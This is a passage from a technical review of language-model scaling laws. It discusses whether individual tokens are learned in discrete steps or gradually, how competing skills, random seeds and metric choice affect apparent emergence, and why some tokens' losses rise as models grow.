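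They then compared the model with real two-layer networks. After they fitted one number to a network trained on a single puzzle, the model predicted when each skill would emerge in a network trained on five puzzles. This is a stronger test than matching an exponent, because it checks each skill's curve as well as the sum of the curves.

### Learning a feature on first sight

Two years before the quantization model, Hutter (2021), in *Learning Curve Theory*, analysed an even simpler learner. It memorises every example it sees. When it comes across a feature (a word, say) that it has seen before, it recalls the right answer, and otherwise it makes an error. If feature i has probability θᵢ, the chance that the learner has not seen it in n examples is (1 − θᵢ)^n, so the expected error on the next example is

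Σᵢ θᵢ·(1 − θᵢ)^n

Most of this sum comes from features with frequencies near 1/n. The learner has almost certainly seen the more common ones already, and the rarer ones seldom come up. If the frequencies are proportional to i^(−(α+1)), the error falls as n^(−α/(α+1)), with the same exponent as data scaling in the quantization model.

In Hutter's calculation, the shape of the curve depends on the frequencies of the features. If m features are equally common, the error falls exponentially, as e^(−n/m). If the frequencies fall exponentially from one feature to the next, the error falls as 1/n, which is much steeper than the curves for real networks. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025) describes a related case, in which a network classifies data generated by a hierarchy of equally common rules. The network learns all the rules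 once the training set passes a certain size, so the error falls in a single S-shaped drop. Learning in discrete pieces therefore produces a power law only if the pieces differ widely in frequency.

Word frequencies do differ widely. Hutter took the first 20,469 words of a book and calculated the learning curve for sorting them into classes. A power law fitted the curve reasonably well over a moderate range, but at larger n the error fell faster than the power law because the book contains a finite number of different words.

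The curve from any single run of this learner is very noisy, partly because each prediction is either right or wrong. When the expected error is 1%, a steady average takes far more than 100 runs. A large test set also averages out this noise, but it doesn't remove the variation from which rare features happened to appear in the training set. Hutter found that averaging the error over the course of training gives a smooth curve even from one run.

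Michaud and colleagues point out that a threshold of many examples reduces the noise too. Suppose one feature appears twice as often as it must for its average number of examples to reach the threshold, and another appears half as often as it must. If the threshold is one example, the training set contains 2 examples of the first feature on average and 0.5 of the second. It will have no example of the first about 14% of the time, and at least one of the second about 39% of the time. If the threshold is 100, the averages are 200 and 50, and a training set will almost never contain too few examples of the first or enough of the second. More generally, if the threshold is τ examples, the time a network takes to reach it varies between runs by a fraction of about 1/√τ. With a threshold of 100, two runs on different samples of the same text would learn the quanta at nearly the same points.

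### Skills that compete or depend on one another

In the quantization model, a network learns each skill independently of the others. In *Physics of Skill Learning*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a small network on two parity puzzles, one of which appeared ten times as often as the other. The rare puzzle took only about twice as long to learn, not the ten times as long expected if the two were learned independently. The network made little progress on the rare puzzle until it had finished learning the common one, which Liu and colleagues call the Domino effect.

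They trace it to the optimizer, the procedure that turns gradients (the directions that would reduce the loss) into changes in the parameters. In plain gradient descent, the gradients from two skills add up, and neither skill affects the other's progress. SignGD uses only the sign of each parameter's gradient, so if the common skill has a much larger gradient than the rare one, it determines nearly all the signs. The common skill's gradient shrinks once the network has learned it, and the rare skill then determines the signs and gets full-size updates. Adam, the optimizer most developers have used for language models, falls between the two.

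In the extreme case, every skill takes the same time, t₀, to learn, and the nth is finished after n·t₀. The number of skills a network has learned is then proportional to the number of steps, so the exponent for steps is α, the same as for parameters. The quantization model predicts α/(α+1), which according to Liu and colleagues is usually too low. When they trained networks on the 500 puzzles with several settings of Adam, the exponent changed with the settings, and for the best-performing settings it tended to fall between the two predictions.

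This disagreement is almost impossible to settle from the average loss at the exponents that Michaud and colleagues measured in language models. When α is 0.083, the Domino model predicts an exponent of 0.083 for training steps and the quantization model predicts 0.077. The difference is larger for the fits by Hoffmann and colleagues, which include a loss floor. Their exponents were 0.34 for parameters and 0.28 for data, where the quantization model would predict 0.25 for data. Liu and colleagues cite a later analysis that fitted the same results better with a data exponent of 0.37, which is closer to the Domino prediction of 0.34. But such fits constrain the theories only loosely, since the same results have given both 0.28 and 0.37.

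Skills can also build on one another. Liu and colleagues trained a network to compute three parities: that of bits 1 and 2, that of bits 3 and 4, and that of all four. The third is hard to learn from scratch but easy to work out from the first two, and the network started to learn it just after mastering them. When the third task used four unrelated bits instead, the network learned it much later. All the tasks were equally frequent, so frequency can't explain the order. In a simulation with a chain of dependent skills, the network learned the rarest skill first, because the others depended on it.

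This undermines the second hypothesis, which orders the quanta by frequency. A power law could still result, but its exponent would depend on when skills become learnable as well as on how often they are needed to predict text. Michaud and colleagues had mentioned this possibility, suggesting that it might make more sense to think of quanta as a hierarchy in which some depend on others. They also said their riskiest assumption was probably that everything a model learns is discrete.

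### An exponent from the statistics of text

The theories so far start from a list of skills that nobody can observe directly in natural text. Cagnetta and colleagues, who describe learning as the use of longer and longer contexts, start from two quantities that they can measure:

- The correlation between tokens n positions apart weakens as n^(−β).
- The uncertainty about the next token, given the n tokens before it, approaches its minimum as n^(−γ).

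The derivation compares a signal with noise. In a training set of P tokens, random variation in the counts produces spurious correlations with a size of about P^(−1/2). A model can make use of tokens n positions back only if the real correlation at that distance is larger than this. The greatest usable distance is therefore the one at which n^(−β) equals P^(−1/2), so it grows as P^(1/(2β)). If the model makes good use of everything within that distance, its reducible loss is proportional to the uncertainty that remains there, which is

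(P^(1/(2β)))^(−γ) = P^(−γ/(2β))

| Training text | γ | β | Predicted exponent for data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple stories | 0.325 | 0.88 | 0.185 ± 0.013 |
| Wikipedia articles | 0.265 | 0.94 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |

For the stories, doubling the usable distance takes about 3.4 times as much text. The predicted exponents agreed with the measured ones within the margins of error over most of the range that Cagnetta and colleagues tested.

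The prediction is not fitted to the loss curve, which is an advantage over the quantization model, where α comes from the curve it is supposed to explain. But the prediction still depends partly on trained models. There are far too many possible contexts to measure the uncertainty by counting, so Cagnetta and colleagues estimated γ from the losses at each context length of the models they had trained on the most text. Several different kinds of model gave similar values, which suggests that γ is a property of the text. Another limitation is that the experiments reached usable distances of only a few tens of tokens, whereas current commercial models have contexts of more than 100,000.

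This derivation does not require quanta. The model still learns patterns in sequence, but the order depends on how far back each pattern reaches. Both accounts could be partly right, since a common skill may also need only nearby words.

*The Semantic Landscape Paradigm for Neural Networks* (Gokhale, 2023) reaches a power law differently, by treating training as a random walk between internal algorithms. Cagnetta and colleagues cite experiments with artificial data in which the loss followed a power law even though the data contained no obvious power law.

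### The same average from smooth curves

Many mechanisms produce a power law, so finding one in the average loss is weak evidence for any of them. It also doesn't show whether individual tokens improve in steps. Suppose that the reducible loss on every token starts at 1 nat and decays as e^(−ra) as the scale a grows, and that tokens differ only in their rate r. Half the tokens have a rate of 1, a quarter have a rate of 1/4, an eighth have a rate of 1/16, and so on.

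| Share of tokens | Rate r | Loss at a = 1 | a = 4 | a = 16 | a = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1 | 0.368 | 0.018 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| 1/4 | 1/4 | 0.779 | 0.368 | 0.018 | 0.000 |
| 1/8 | 1/16 | 0.939 | 0.779 | 0.368 | 0.018 |
| 1/16 | 1/64 | 0.984 | 0.939 | 0.779 | 0.368 |
| Remaining 1/16 | Slower still | 0.998 | 0.991 | 0.965 | 0.872 |
| Mean | | 0.620 | 0.319 | 0.160 | 0.080 |

The mean roughly halves each time scale quadruples, so it closely follows a power law with an exponent of 0.5. The individual curves are exponentials, not power laws, and none has a sudden drop. Hutter calls the mean a superposition of exponentials. As scale grows, the fast tokens finish improving and slower ones account for the further drop in the mean. *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026) extends the idea to learning in general, where practice in a uniform environment gives an exponential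 curve and practice in an environment with many rare situations gives a power law.

Now suppose instead that each token's loss is 1 until the model learns it and 0 afterwards. The mean loss is then the share of tokens that the model hasn't learned yet. If the model has learned 38% of them by scale 1, 68% by scale 4, 84% by scale 16 and 92% by scale 64, the means are the same as in the table. The match can be exact at every other scale too, because the share of unlearned tokens can follow any falling curve that starts at 1.

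A logarithmic axis can also make gradual learning look abrupt. Researchers usually plot scale on one, and an exponential decay then looks like a plateau, a drop and another plateau, even though scale must grow 22-fold for the loss to fall from 90% of its starting value to 10%. Telling a true step from gradual improvement therefore requires measuring the width of the drop. Wang and colleagues fit both a learning time and a width to each token's drop.

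In this artificial case, the mean of the squared losses would be enough to tell the two kinds of learning apart. At scale 4, it is about 0.23 for the tokens that improve gradually and 0.32 for the ones that learn in steps, since squaring a loss of 0 or 1 leaves it unchanged. Researchers can't calculate it from the mean loss, so they have to do so while the losses on individual tokens are still available.

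## Do real language models learn in steps?

There is good evidence that a language model's loss on different tokens falls at different scales. The evidence that the loss on each token falls abruptly is weaker, and comes mostly from one large study and several experiments on small models.

### Monogenic and polygenic tokens

Michaud and colleagues examined the losses of Pythia models of different sizes on many individual tokens. On some tokens, the loss dropped between two sizes and was otherwise level, but on most it fell at several sizes. They use terms from genetics, calling a token monogenic if predicting it depends on a single quantum, and polygenic if many quanta each improve the prediction a little. For example, predicting "time" after "Once upon a" may require only one memorised phrase, while predicting the last word of a sentence in a detective novel may depend on grammar, the characters'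 names and the plot so far.

These labels explain the curves only if quanta exist and larger networks add to what smaller ones have learned, and Michaud and colleagues acknowledge neither is certain. The labels also make the theory hard to refute with loss curves. Suppose a token's loss falls from 5 nats to 1 because larger networks learn 20 more quanta, each removing 0.2 nats. With only seven model sizes to compare, the curve would look the same as one without steps. Michaud and colleagues concede that a smooth process might be a simpler explanation than a large number of highly polygenic tokens.

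Abrupt curves are ambiguous too, because a single training run at each size can't rule out chance.

### Looking for quanta in the gradients

Michaud and colleagues also tried to find the quanta directly. For each token, they calculated the gradient of the loss, which shows how training on that token would change the model's parameters. If two tokens have similar gradients, the model probably uses the same mechanism to predict both. They then used a clustering algorithm to group tokens with similar gradients.

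The calculation is expensive, so they applied it only to the smallest Pythia model and to 10,000 tokens. They chose tokens with a loss below 0.1 nats, because if the model can't predict a token, there is no working mechanism to find. They also left out tokens that the model could predict by copying a three-token sequence from earlier in the text. They set the number of clusters to 400, and many of the clusters made sense, though not all. In most clusters, the model predicted the same token for the same reason, and in one it predicted the next number in many different numerical sequences.

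The cluster sizes provide a test of the theory. The Pythia models' exponent of 0.083 implies that the kth most common quantum has a frequency proportional to k^(−1.083), so a plot of cluster size against rank on logarithmic axes should have a slope of about −1.08. The measured slope was about −1.24 between ranks 100 and 1,000. Michaud and colleagues put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, so the two figures are compatible.

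The measurement is also compatible with many other exponents. A slope between −1.04 and −1.44 corresponds to an α between 0.04 and 0.44. Under the quantization model, halving the reducible loss would take about 33 million times as many parameters if α is 0.04 and about five times as many if α is 0.44. The method was also inaccurate on the parity puzzles, where Michaud and colleagues had set the frequencies to give a slope of −1.4 but measured about −1.1. Each token can belong to only one cluster, so the method treats every token as monogenic, which they call "likely unrealistic".

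### Fitting a step to every token

Wang and colleagues have done the largest study of single-token losses so far, using more than 110 training runs and 1,178 GPU-days. They trained the models on a mixture of Chinese and English writing, mathematics, reasoning, books, papers and code.

| Scale axis | Models | Training data | Runs | GPU-days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps | 1.5 billion parameters | 300 billion tokens | 1, plus 2 repeats | 133 |
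| Data | 290 million parameters | 1 to 35 billion tokens | 50 | 358 |
| Model size | About 400 million to 6 billion parameters | 10 billion tokens | 60 | 422 |

On the data and size axes, they tuned the training settings at each scale and used the best results. They measured model size by the computation needed per token, because some models were mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters on each token.

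They then fitted an S-shaped curve, called a sigmoid, to the losses on each token:

ℓ(a) ≈ ℓ_after + Δ·[1 − σ(λ(a − τ))], where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

- τ is the learning time, the point on the axis at the centre of the drop.
- Δ is the size of the drop. It is negative if the loss rises.
- λ is the sharpness. The middle 80% of the drop takes up a distance of about 4.4/λ on the axis.
- ℓ_after is the loss once the drop is over.

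For example, if ℓ_after is 0.5, Δ is 3, λ is 0.01 per step and τ is 10,000 steps, the loss starts at 3.5 and is 2.0 at step 10,000. The middle 80% of the drop takes about 440 steps. Wang and colleagues use the formula to find the main change in a noisy curve, and don't claim that losses follow it exactly.

If tokens learn in similar steps at different times, the slope of the average loss should depend mainly on how many tokens are learning at each moment. Wang and colleagues tested this as follows:

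1. Take the slope of each fitted sigmoid, which is a pulse centred on the token's learning time.
2. Shift all the pulses to the same centre and average them.
3. Count how many tokens have each learning time, which gives the learning-time spectrum.
4. Place a copy of the average pulse at every learning time in the spectrum, add the copies up and compare the total with the measured slope of the average loss.

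The calculation replaces each token's drop in loss with the average drop and keeps only the timing. For example, if 1% of tokens have learning times within a given stretch of 1,000 steps and the average drop is 0.8, the mean loss falls by about 0.008 over that stretch. The rebuilt slope closely matched the measured slope on all three axes.

The spectrum roughly followed a power law, with many tokens learned early and progressively fewer later, as a power law in the average loss requires. If the reducible loss is proportional to a^(−α), its slope is proportional to a^(−(α+1)), so the number of tokens learned per step has to fall at that rate too. When α is 0.083, each doubling of scale removes about 94% as much loss as the previous doubling, so learning is concentrated at the start of a linear axis but spread almost evenly along a logarithmic one.

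To check that the result didn't depend on their main setup, Wang and colleagues repeated the analysis on a conventional model with 19 million parameters, using different mixtures of training text and two tokenizers. R², the share of the variation in the measured slope that the rebuilt slope accounts for, was between 0.955 and 0.988 in the four versions. For the large runs, they show the match in plots but don't give an R².

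### How much the sigmoid fits show

In these results, the best evidence for steps is that the pulses had nearly the same shape wherever they fell on the axis. Many kinds of gradual learning would not produce this. If each token's loss decayed exponentially at its own rate, a token that improved 16 times later would have a pulse 16 times as wide. Wang and colleagues sorted the tokens into 40 groups by learning time and found similar pulses in all of them. The average pulses for different kinds of text, such as code and web pages, were also almost identical in shape.

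But all of these are averages over many tokens, and averages can match when individual curves don't. It is also unsurprising that the mean of the fitted sigmoids matched the mean loss, because each fit has four free parameters and any flexible curve would follow the data closely. A very wide sigmoid is almost a straight line over the measured range, so a sigmoid can closely fit the loss of a token that improves steadily throughout training.

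Noise can also create false steps. If a token's loss wanders without a trend, the best-fitting sigmoid will often have a narrow step wherever the loss happened to shift. Wang and colleagues allowed steps to go up as well as down, so false steps should partly cancel in the average loss, but each one still adds a learning time to the spectrum. Fitting the same formula to artificial curves with no trend would show how common false steps are.

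The drops are also smaller than the word "learned" suggests. The median size was about 0.8. Whether that is in nats or bits, the model roughly doubled the probability of the correct token, for example from 10% to 20%. A typical step is therefore a partial improvement, which fits polygenic tokens more easily than the puzzles, where a network goes from guessing to being almost certain.

### An arithmetic task with known difficulty

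Nobody can set the difficulty of natural text in advance, so Wang and colleagues also trained models on artificial arithmetic. Each example was an expression of additions, subtractions and multiplications, with an answer between 0 and 22 (the arithmetic wraps around at 23). The length of the expression, from 1 to 10, set its difficulty. They trained a small transformer for 400,000 steps and counted only the loss on the answer.

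When all ten lengths were equally common, the average loss fell in something much closer to a straight line than a power law, though the model still learned the shortest expressions first and the longest last. The loss on a typical answer started near the level of random guessing, fell over a limited period and ended close to zero. The aligned pulses were again very similar, with one common shape accounting for about 86% of their energy (the sum of their squared values). The size and sharpness of a drop did not depend strongly on when it happened.

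This is the clearest evidence that the distribution of difficulty determines the shape of the average curve. Wang and colleagues used the same task, model and training settings on a second dataset, in which an expression's frequency was proportional to its length to the power −2, and the rebuilt slope again matched the measured one. But they don't report whether the average loss on that dataset followed a power law. They have therefore shown that removing the long tail of difficulty removes the power law, but not that restoring the tail brings it back.

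The task also makes steps more likely, because each question has exactly one right answer and a partly correct procedure is of little use. This is rarely true of predicting the next word of a news report.

### Changing the order of learning

Wang and colleagues then used learning times to speed up training. They trained a 290-million-parameter model and estimated the learning times of a billion tokens from its checkpoints. They scored each training sample by the fraction of its tokens with learning times between steps 2,000 and 3,800, and sorted the samples into ten groups by score. They continued training from step 2,000 with more samples from the highest-scoring groups and fewer from the lowest. This gave the 11% faster fall in held-out loss.

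In the arithmetic task, the researchers could target examples much more precisely. They moved 10 percentage points of the training mixture from examples the model had learned early to examples it was about to learn. Depending on when they made the change, the model reached a target loss 2.3 to 5.6 times as fast, with the largest gains late in training. The drops in loss came earlier but were no steeper. Extra training on examples far behind or far ahead of the model's current stage had little effect. The gain on real text was probably smaller because a document contains tokens with many different learning times, and the researchers could only reweight whole documents.

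These experiments show that learning times aren't just a by-product of curve fitting, since acting on them changes how fast the loss falls, but they don't show that learning is abrupt. Picking out the samples that are about to improve would help just as much if they improved gradually. Wang and colleagues got a similar result without assuming that samples are learned in steps. They fitted a power law to the loss on each whole sample, used it to predict which samples would improve most, and updated the training mixture as the model learned. Training was about 1.12 times as fast as with the original mixture.

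### Power laws for single tokens

*Understanding Scaling Laws With Token-Level Analysis*, a 2026 workshop paper at the machine learning conference ICLR, reports different behavior for single tokens. The researchers trained OLMo 2 models on several amounts of data and recorded the loss on each held-out token. The curves varied widely, were often noisy, and had no obvious formula in common, but a power law fitted a substantial fraction of them well. The familiar power law in the average loss appeared only after averaging over enough tokens, and the error of the fit shrank quickly as the number of tokens grew.

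Wang and colleagues had concluded from their curves that single tokens do not follow power laws. Both studies find that tokens differ greatly and that the smooth curve comes from averaging, so they differ only on the shape of a single token's curve. Much of this disagreement could come from the choice of formula, because a good fit to one formula does not rule out the other. A straight line accounts for 75% of the variation in a loss that has one sharp step in the middle of the measured range. A power law with a small exponent is almost a straight line on a logarithmic axis, so it can fit a step moderately well when the measurements are evenly spaced on that axis. Noise makes a moderate fit hard to distinguish from a good one.

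A linear axis can also make a smooth power law look like a step. Suppose a token's loss is exactly 4·a^(−0.5) from a = 1 to a = 100. Half of the total fall happens by a = 3.3 and 90% by a = 28. On a linear axis, which Wang and colleagues used for their sigmoids, this looks like a drop at the left edge followed by a long plateau, so a sigmoid fit would count the token as learned early. Such tokens may account for some of the crowding of learning times at the start of the axis.

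The choice of tokens also affects the impression, because Wang and colleagues chose to display curves with a clear signal, which favours tokens whose loss drops visibly. A token whose loss changes by 0.1 over the whole run could fit either formula.

Wang and colleagues' use of power laws for whole training samples is consistent with their claim about tokens. The loss on a sample is an average over its tokens, and the workshop paper found that averaging makes a power law appear. To find out whether a power law or a sigmoid better describes the loss on single tokens, someone would have to fit both to the same curves, with a penalty for the sigmoid's extra parameters, and check which better predicts checkpoints left out of the fit. Wang and colleagues' published loss curves would be enough for this.

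### Breakthroughs hidden in the loss on one token

If a token is polygenic, its loss may look smooth because several steps overlap. In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) tried to separate the steps by dividing the change in each token's loss among directions in the model's parameter space. Each direction's part of the change between two checkpoints is approximately the distance the parameters moved in that direction multiplied by the slope of the token's loss in that direction. Adding up these parts over training gives a separate loss curve for each direction. The researchers used the directions in which the loss has the highest curvature and included a correction for that curvature.

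They first tested the method on a model with 9 million parameters that learned to add three-digit numbers. They knew the model needed two kinds of skill, working out each digit of the answer and carrying a 1 from the previous digit. When they grouped tokens by their ordinary loss curves, the groups matched digit positions but not carrying, and at most 51% of the tokens in any group involved a carry. When they grouped tokens by the separate curves for each direction, 97% of the tokens in the best group involved a carry.

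They also counted groups with a hidden breakthrough, where learning suddenly sped up after the ordinary loss had levelled off. They found one in about 36% of the groups based on separate directions and in none of the groups based on ordinary loss.

In a model with 40 million parameters trained on Wikipedia, the groups often corresponded to points of grammar, such as predicting "to" or "from" after the first clause of a sentence. The groups' loss curves for a single direction changed suddenly, while their ordinary loss curves stayed smooth.

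These findings support the idea that a smooth loss can conceal separate steps, but the evidence has two weaknesses. First, there are many ways to divide a smooth curve into parts, and some will contain sudden changes whether or not the model learned anything distinct at that point. Second, Kangaslahti and colleagues had to work out what the Wikipedia groups had in common after finding them. The match with carrying is reassuring because they knew about that skill independently.

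In each direction, they also kept only the tokens whose loss in that direction fell over training, which removed slightly more than half of the Wikipedia tokens on average. This favours groups of tokens that the model seems to be learning. The models were very small, and the method needs closely spaced checkpoints, which would take a lot of storage for a large model.

### Jumps that come from the metric

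Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo raised a different objection to sudden learning in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), arguing that many apparent jumps come from the metric used to score a model's answers. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes their claim that "nonlinear or discontinuous metrics produce seemingly emergent abilities", while linear or continuous metrics show smooth, predictable improvement. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives accuracy and exact match as examples of scores that jump while the loss or the probability of each token changes smoothly.

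Suppose that an answer is ten tokens long, that the model has the same loss on each token, and that this loss halves every time scale grows by a fixed factor. The loss then follows a perfect power law, but the chance of getting the whole answer right doesn't appear to:

| Loss per token, in nats | Probability of each token | Probability of all ten |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 0.005% |
| 0.5 | 61% | 0.7% |
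| 0.25 | 78% | 8% |
| 0.125 | 88% | 29% |
| 0.0625 | 94% | 54% |

On a graph of exact-match accuracy, the model would seem unable to do the task at first and then to learn it quickly.

This explains some sudden gains on benchmarks, but not sudden drops in the loss on a single token. That loss is a continuous function of the probability the model gave to the correct token, with no threshold to cross and no requirement to get ten tokens right at once. If it drops sharply, the probability rose sharply, although the cause could still be noise or widely spaced checkpoints.

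Some jumps on benchmarks also remain under continuous metrics. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracked models on MMLU and C-Eval, two large sets of multiple-choice questions, using the probability of the correct choice and the Brier score, which measures the squared distance between a model's probabilities and the right answer. Like accuracy, both metrics improved markedly only after the training loss had fallen below a certain level.

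### Many seeds at each scale

To tell a genuine step from an accident, researchers can train many models of the same size that differ only in their random seed, which sets the starting parameters and often the order of the training text. Michaud and colleagues suggested doing this for the tokens whose loss fell abruptly, to see whether the mean loss across seeds would fall smoothly. Later experiments show that the mean isn't enough to tell the two apart.

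Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small transformers with hundreds of seeds on sums of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40 digits. At many sizes, the models fell into two groups, one that could do the longer sums and one that mostly couldn't. The most common result jumped from failure to success at a particular size, but the share of successful models and the mean accuracy rose gradually.

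The models still fell into two groups when Zhao and colleagues replaced accuracy with a continuous measure, the largest loss on any token of the answer. Average performance can therefore improve smoothly with model size even if performance for each seed jumps at a particular size, because that size varies from seed to seed. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), another survey, also lists such two-group results among the jumps that remain under continuous metrics.

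Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern in Qwen2.5, a family of open language models. Training many large models from scratch would have taken too much compute, so they reset the last attention layer and the output layer to new random parameters, then continued training on news articles mixed with MMLU questions. They did this 80 times for each mixture. With 10% MMLU data, the models with 0.5 billion parameters either failed to answer in the required format or reached at least 25% accuracy, the level of random guessing. All the models with 1.5 billion parameters scored about as well as guessing or better. The losses of the smaller models also fell into two groups. But restarting two layers is a limited substitute for independent training runs, and much of the difference was in whether the model learned the answer format.

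*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing single tokens. It uses ten seeds at each of five sizes of Pythia, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, and each task is to predict one token in context. In one task, the text counts from 1 to 9, starts again and stops at 8, so the next token should be "9". All ten models at each of the two largest sizes learned this, but some of the smaller models never did. The models learned it at very different points in training depending on the seed, but larger models learned it earlier on average.

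The probability of the correct token stayed very small and then jumped between two checkpoints 1,000 steps apart. A graph of probability can exaggerate such a jump. If the probability rises from 0.01% to 0.1%, 1%, 10% and then nearly 100%, the loss falls by 2.3 nats each time, but the graph looks flat until near the end.

Baherwani and colleagues found better evidence of a step inside the models. They compared the attention heads, the parts of a transformer that select which earlier tokens to use, in the checkpoints just before and just after the jump. Copying the attention patterns of up to 16 heads from the later checkpoint into the earlier one recovered most of the improvement. The jump therefore came from a specific change in how the model used earlier tokens.

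These random learning times are compatible with the finding that the same tokens' losses drop at similar points in repeated runs if the order of learning is stable overall but varies in detail. In the arithmetic task, Wang and colleagues compared two models trained on different mixtures and found a correlation of 0.87 between the orders in which they learned the same examples. The differences were larger for examples learned later. A token that a model usually learns in the middle of training could therefore move by thousands of steps between seeds without its rank among a million tokens changing much.

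A decisive test would record the losses on ordinary held-out tokens for many seeds at each size, and compare the losses of individual models as well as their mean:

| How the token is learned | Mean loss across seeds | Losses in the middle of the drop |
|---|---|---|
| Gradually | Falls smoothly | All close to the mean |
| In a step at a fixed size | Drops sharply | All high just below that size, all low just above it |
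| In a step at a size that varies by seed | Falls smoothly | Some high, some low, few in between |

Suppose a token's loss is 4 nats before a model learns it and 0.5 after, and that half the seeds have learned it at a given size. The mean is 2.25 nats, and the standard deviation across seeds is 1.75. If every model had improved gradually to the same point, the mean could also be 2.25, but the standard deviation would be just the ordinary variation between runs, perhaps 0.2. Ten seeds would usually be enough to distinguish the two cases, because if half of seeds learn the token, the chance that all ten or none of them have learned it is about 0.2%.

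The spread would also indicate how polygenic a token is. If the same 3.5-nat drop came from m equal and independent quanta, each learned by half of the seeds, the standard deviation would be 3.5/(2√m), which is 0.88 for 4 quanta and 0.39 for 20. With around 75 quanta, it would be no larger than the ordinary variation of 0.2, so steps would be indistinguishable from gradual learning. The ten-seed Pythia models would be enough for a first attempt. A researcher would only have to run the 50 trained models on the same text and save the loss on every token.

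## Which predictions get worse with scale?

A token's loss can rise as a model grows or trains for longer, even while the mean loss falls. Some of these rises mean the model has become worse at something, but others come from a better prediction or reverse later in training. Researchers also call larger models "worse" when they give a text a lower probability than smaller models do, or choose the wrong answer more often on a test. Either can happen without a higher loss on ordinary text.

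### Rises caused by better predictions

Suppose a sentence can continue in only two ways, one of which occurs 90% of the time and the other 10%. A small model assigns them probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, while a larger model assigns the true probabilities, 0.9 and 0.1.

| Continuation | How often it follows | Small model's loss in nats | Larger model's loss in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 90% | 0.36 | 0.11 |
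| Rare | 10% | 1.20 | 2.30 |
| Mean | | 0.44 | 0.33 |

No model with the same information could do better than the larger one, but the larger model's loss is almost twice the small model's when the rare continuation occurs. A researcher who sorted tokens by whether their loss rises or falls with scale would class these tokens as getting worse.

We can't tell from a single occurrence whether a rise in loss is harmless in this way. The loss on the rare continuation would rise by the same 1.10 nats if the larger model had learned something false. Counting how often each continuation follows the context doesn't help much either, because most contexts longer than a few words appear only once in any collection of text.

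Large rises in loss can't be very common, though, if the larger model's probabilities are the true ones. Let p be those probabilities at some point in a text, and let q be the smaller model's. The loss on token x rises by at least t nats if p(x) is at most e^(−t)·q(x). The chance that the next token is one of these tokens is the sum of their p(x), which is at most e^(−t) times the sum of their q(x). Since the q(x) of all tokens add up to 1, the chance is at most e^(−t). That is at most 37% for a rise of 1 nat or more, 14% for 2 nats and 5% for 3 nats.

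The limit holds at every position, so it also holds for a whole test set, apart from chance variation. If the loss on a tenth of all tokens rose by 3 nats, the larger model would have to be wrong about some of them. A model can stay under the limit and still be wrong, if its errors are rare enough. For a rise of 0.2 nats the limit is 82%, so the 12% of tokens in Lin and colleagues' "low to high" class are no reason to think their model got worse at predicting them.

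A calibration check gives more direct evidence. A researcher can collect every case where the larger model gave a token a probability of about 10% and count how often that token came next. If it came next about one time in ten, those probabilities are right on average. A better model might still be able to tell from earlier text which sentences take the rare continuation, and the loss on that continuation would then fall again.

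### Rises that reverse during training

Models can learn a common pattern before they learn when it doesn't apply. Suppose an article mentions Newark in its first paragraph and later contains the words "New Jersey". Early in training, the model gives "Jersey" a probability of 3% after "New". It then learns that "York" is much more common, and the probability of "Jersey" drops to 1%. Later, it learns to use the mention of Newark, and the probability rises to 60%. The loss on "Jersey" goes from 3.5 nats to 4.6 and then to 0.5. In the middle stage, the model predicts this token worse than before, but its average loss on words after "New" is lower.

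Xia and colleagues found many tokens with loss curves of roughly this shape, although they don't know the cause. They found that the tokens whose loss rose in the 1.3-billion-parameter OPT model after the first 10% of training had a loss that rose and then fell in larger models. They call this double descent, the usual name for a curve that falls, rises and falls again.

Whether a loss falls again after rising seems to depend on how much computation goes into training the model. Xia and colleagues found that on tokens the 6.7-billion-parameter model had got worse at, loss also rose in the larger models and fell again only in the largest, with 175 billion parameters. On tokens the largest model had got worse at, loss rose in the 13- and 30-billion-parameter models only near the end of training. A larger model might recover on these tokens too, but the OPT family stops at 175 billion parameters,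 so these curves can't show whether it would.

Xia and colleagues suggest that the larger models first overfit to these tokens (learn patterns that don't hold for new text) and then generalize better. They compared the tokens' parts of speech and positions with those of other tokens and found no obvious difference. They say they can't tell whether the behavior comes from the data, the training objective or the optimizer. Repetition may contribute, since only 180 billion of the 300 billion tokens in OPT's training were unique. Repeating the analysis on models trained on each text only once would test this.

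### A temporary failure at copying names

Researchers understand the temporary drop in accuracy in the 160-million-parameter Pythia model much better. In the task, the model reads a sentence in which Mary and John go to a store and John gives a drink to someone. It should complete the sentence with "Mary", which appears once, rather than "John", which appears twice. *Copying Before Suppression* counts an answer as correct if "Mary" has a higher probability than "John", so guessing would score 50%.

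Accuracy started near 50%, fell to 32% at step 2,000 and later rose to nearly 100%. Nine other 160-million-parameter runs, which differed in their random seed, starting parameters or order of training text, also all fell below 50%, and their lowest accuracies averaged 28%. The drop is therefore a regular stage in training these models.

*Copying Before Suppression* traces the drop to two mechanisms that develop at different times. At the low point, a group of attention heads was already copying the repeated name to the output. Replacing each head's output with its average on sentences without a repeated name weakened the model's preference for the wrong name. Another head, which lowers the probability of the repeated name in the fully trained model, was barely active at that stage. It directed less than 1% of its attention to the second mention of the name at step 2,000, but 85% at step 3,000.

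Copying the parameters of this one head from the fully trained model into the model at step 2,000 raised accuracy from 32% to 69%. This is strong evidence that the late development of the suppressing head is part of the cause, though other parts must contribute to the rest of the recovery. The experiments don't explain why copying develops first. The role of information about the repeated name reverses similarly in two GPT-2 models and in OLMo, but not necessarily through the same heads.

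Accuracy can fall below chance while the loss on the correct answer also falls, so the result doesn't show that the loss on the correct name rose. When accuracy was lowest, the model gave the correct name an average probability of 1.2% and the repeated name 2.4%, whereas an untrained model would give each about 0.002%. Both probabilities had risen, and accuracy fell because the repeated name's had risen more.

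### Texts that smaller models predict better

The increases in loss described so far are on single tokens. Xia and colleagues also looked for whole texts that smaller models predict better than larger ones, but their first two attempts failed.

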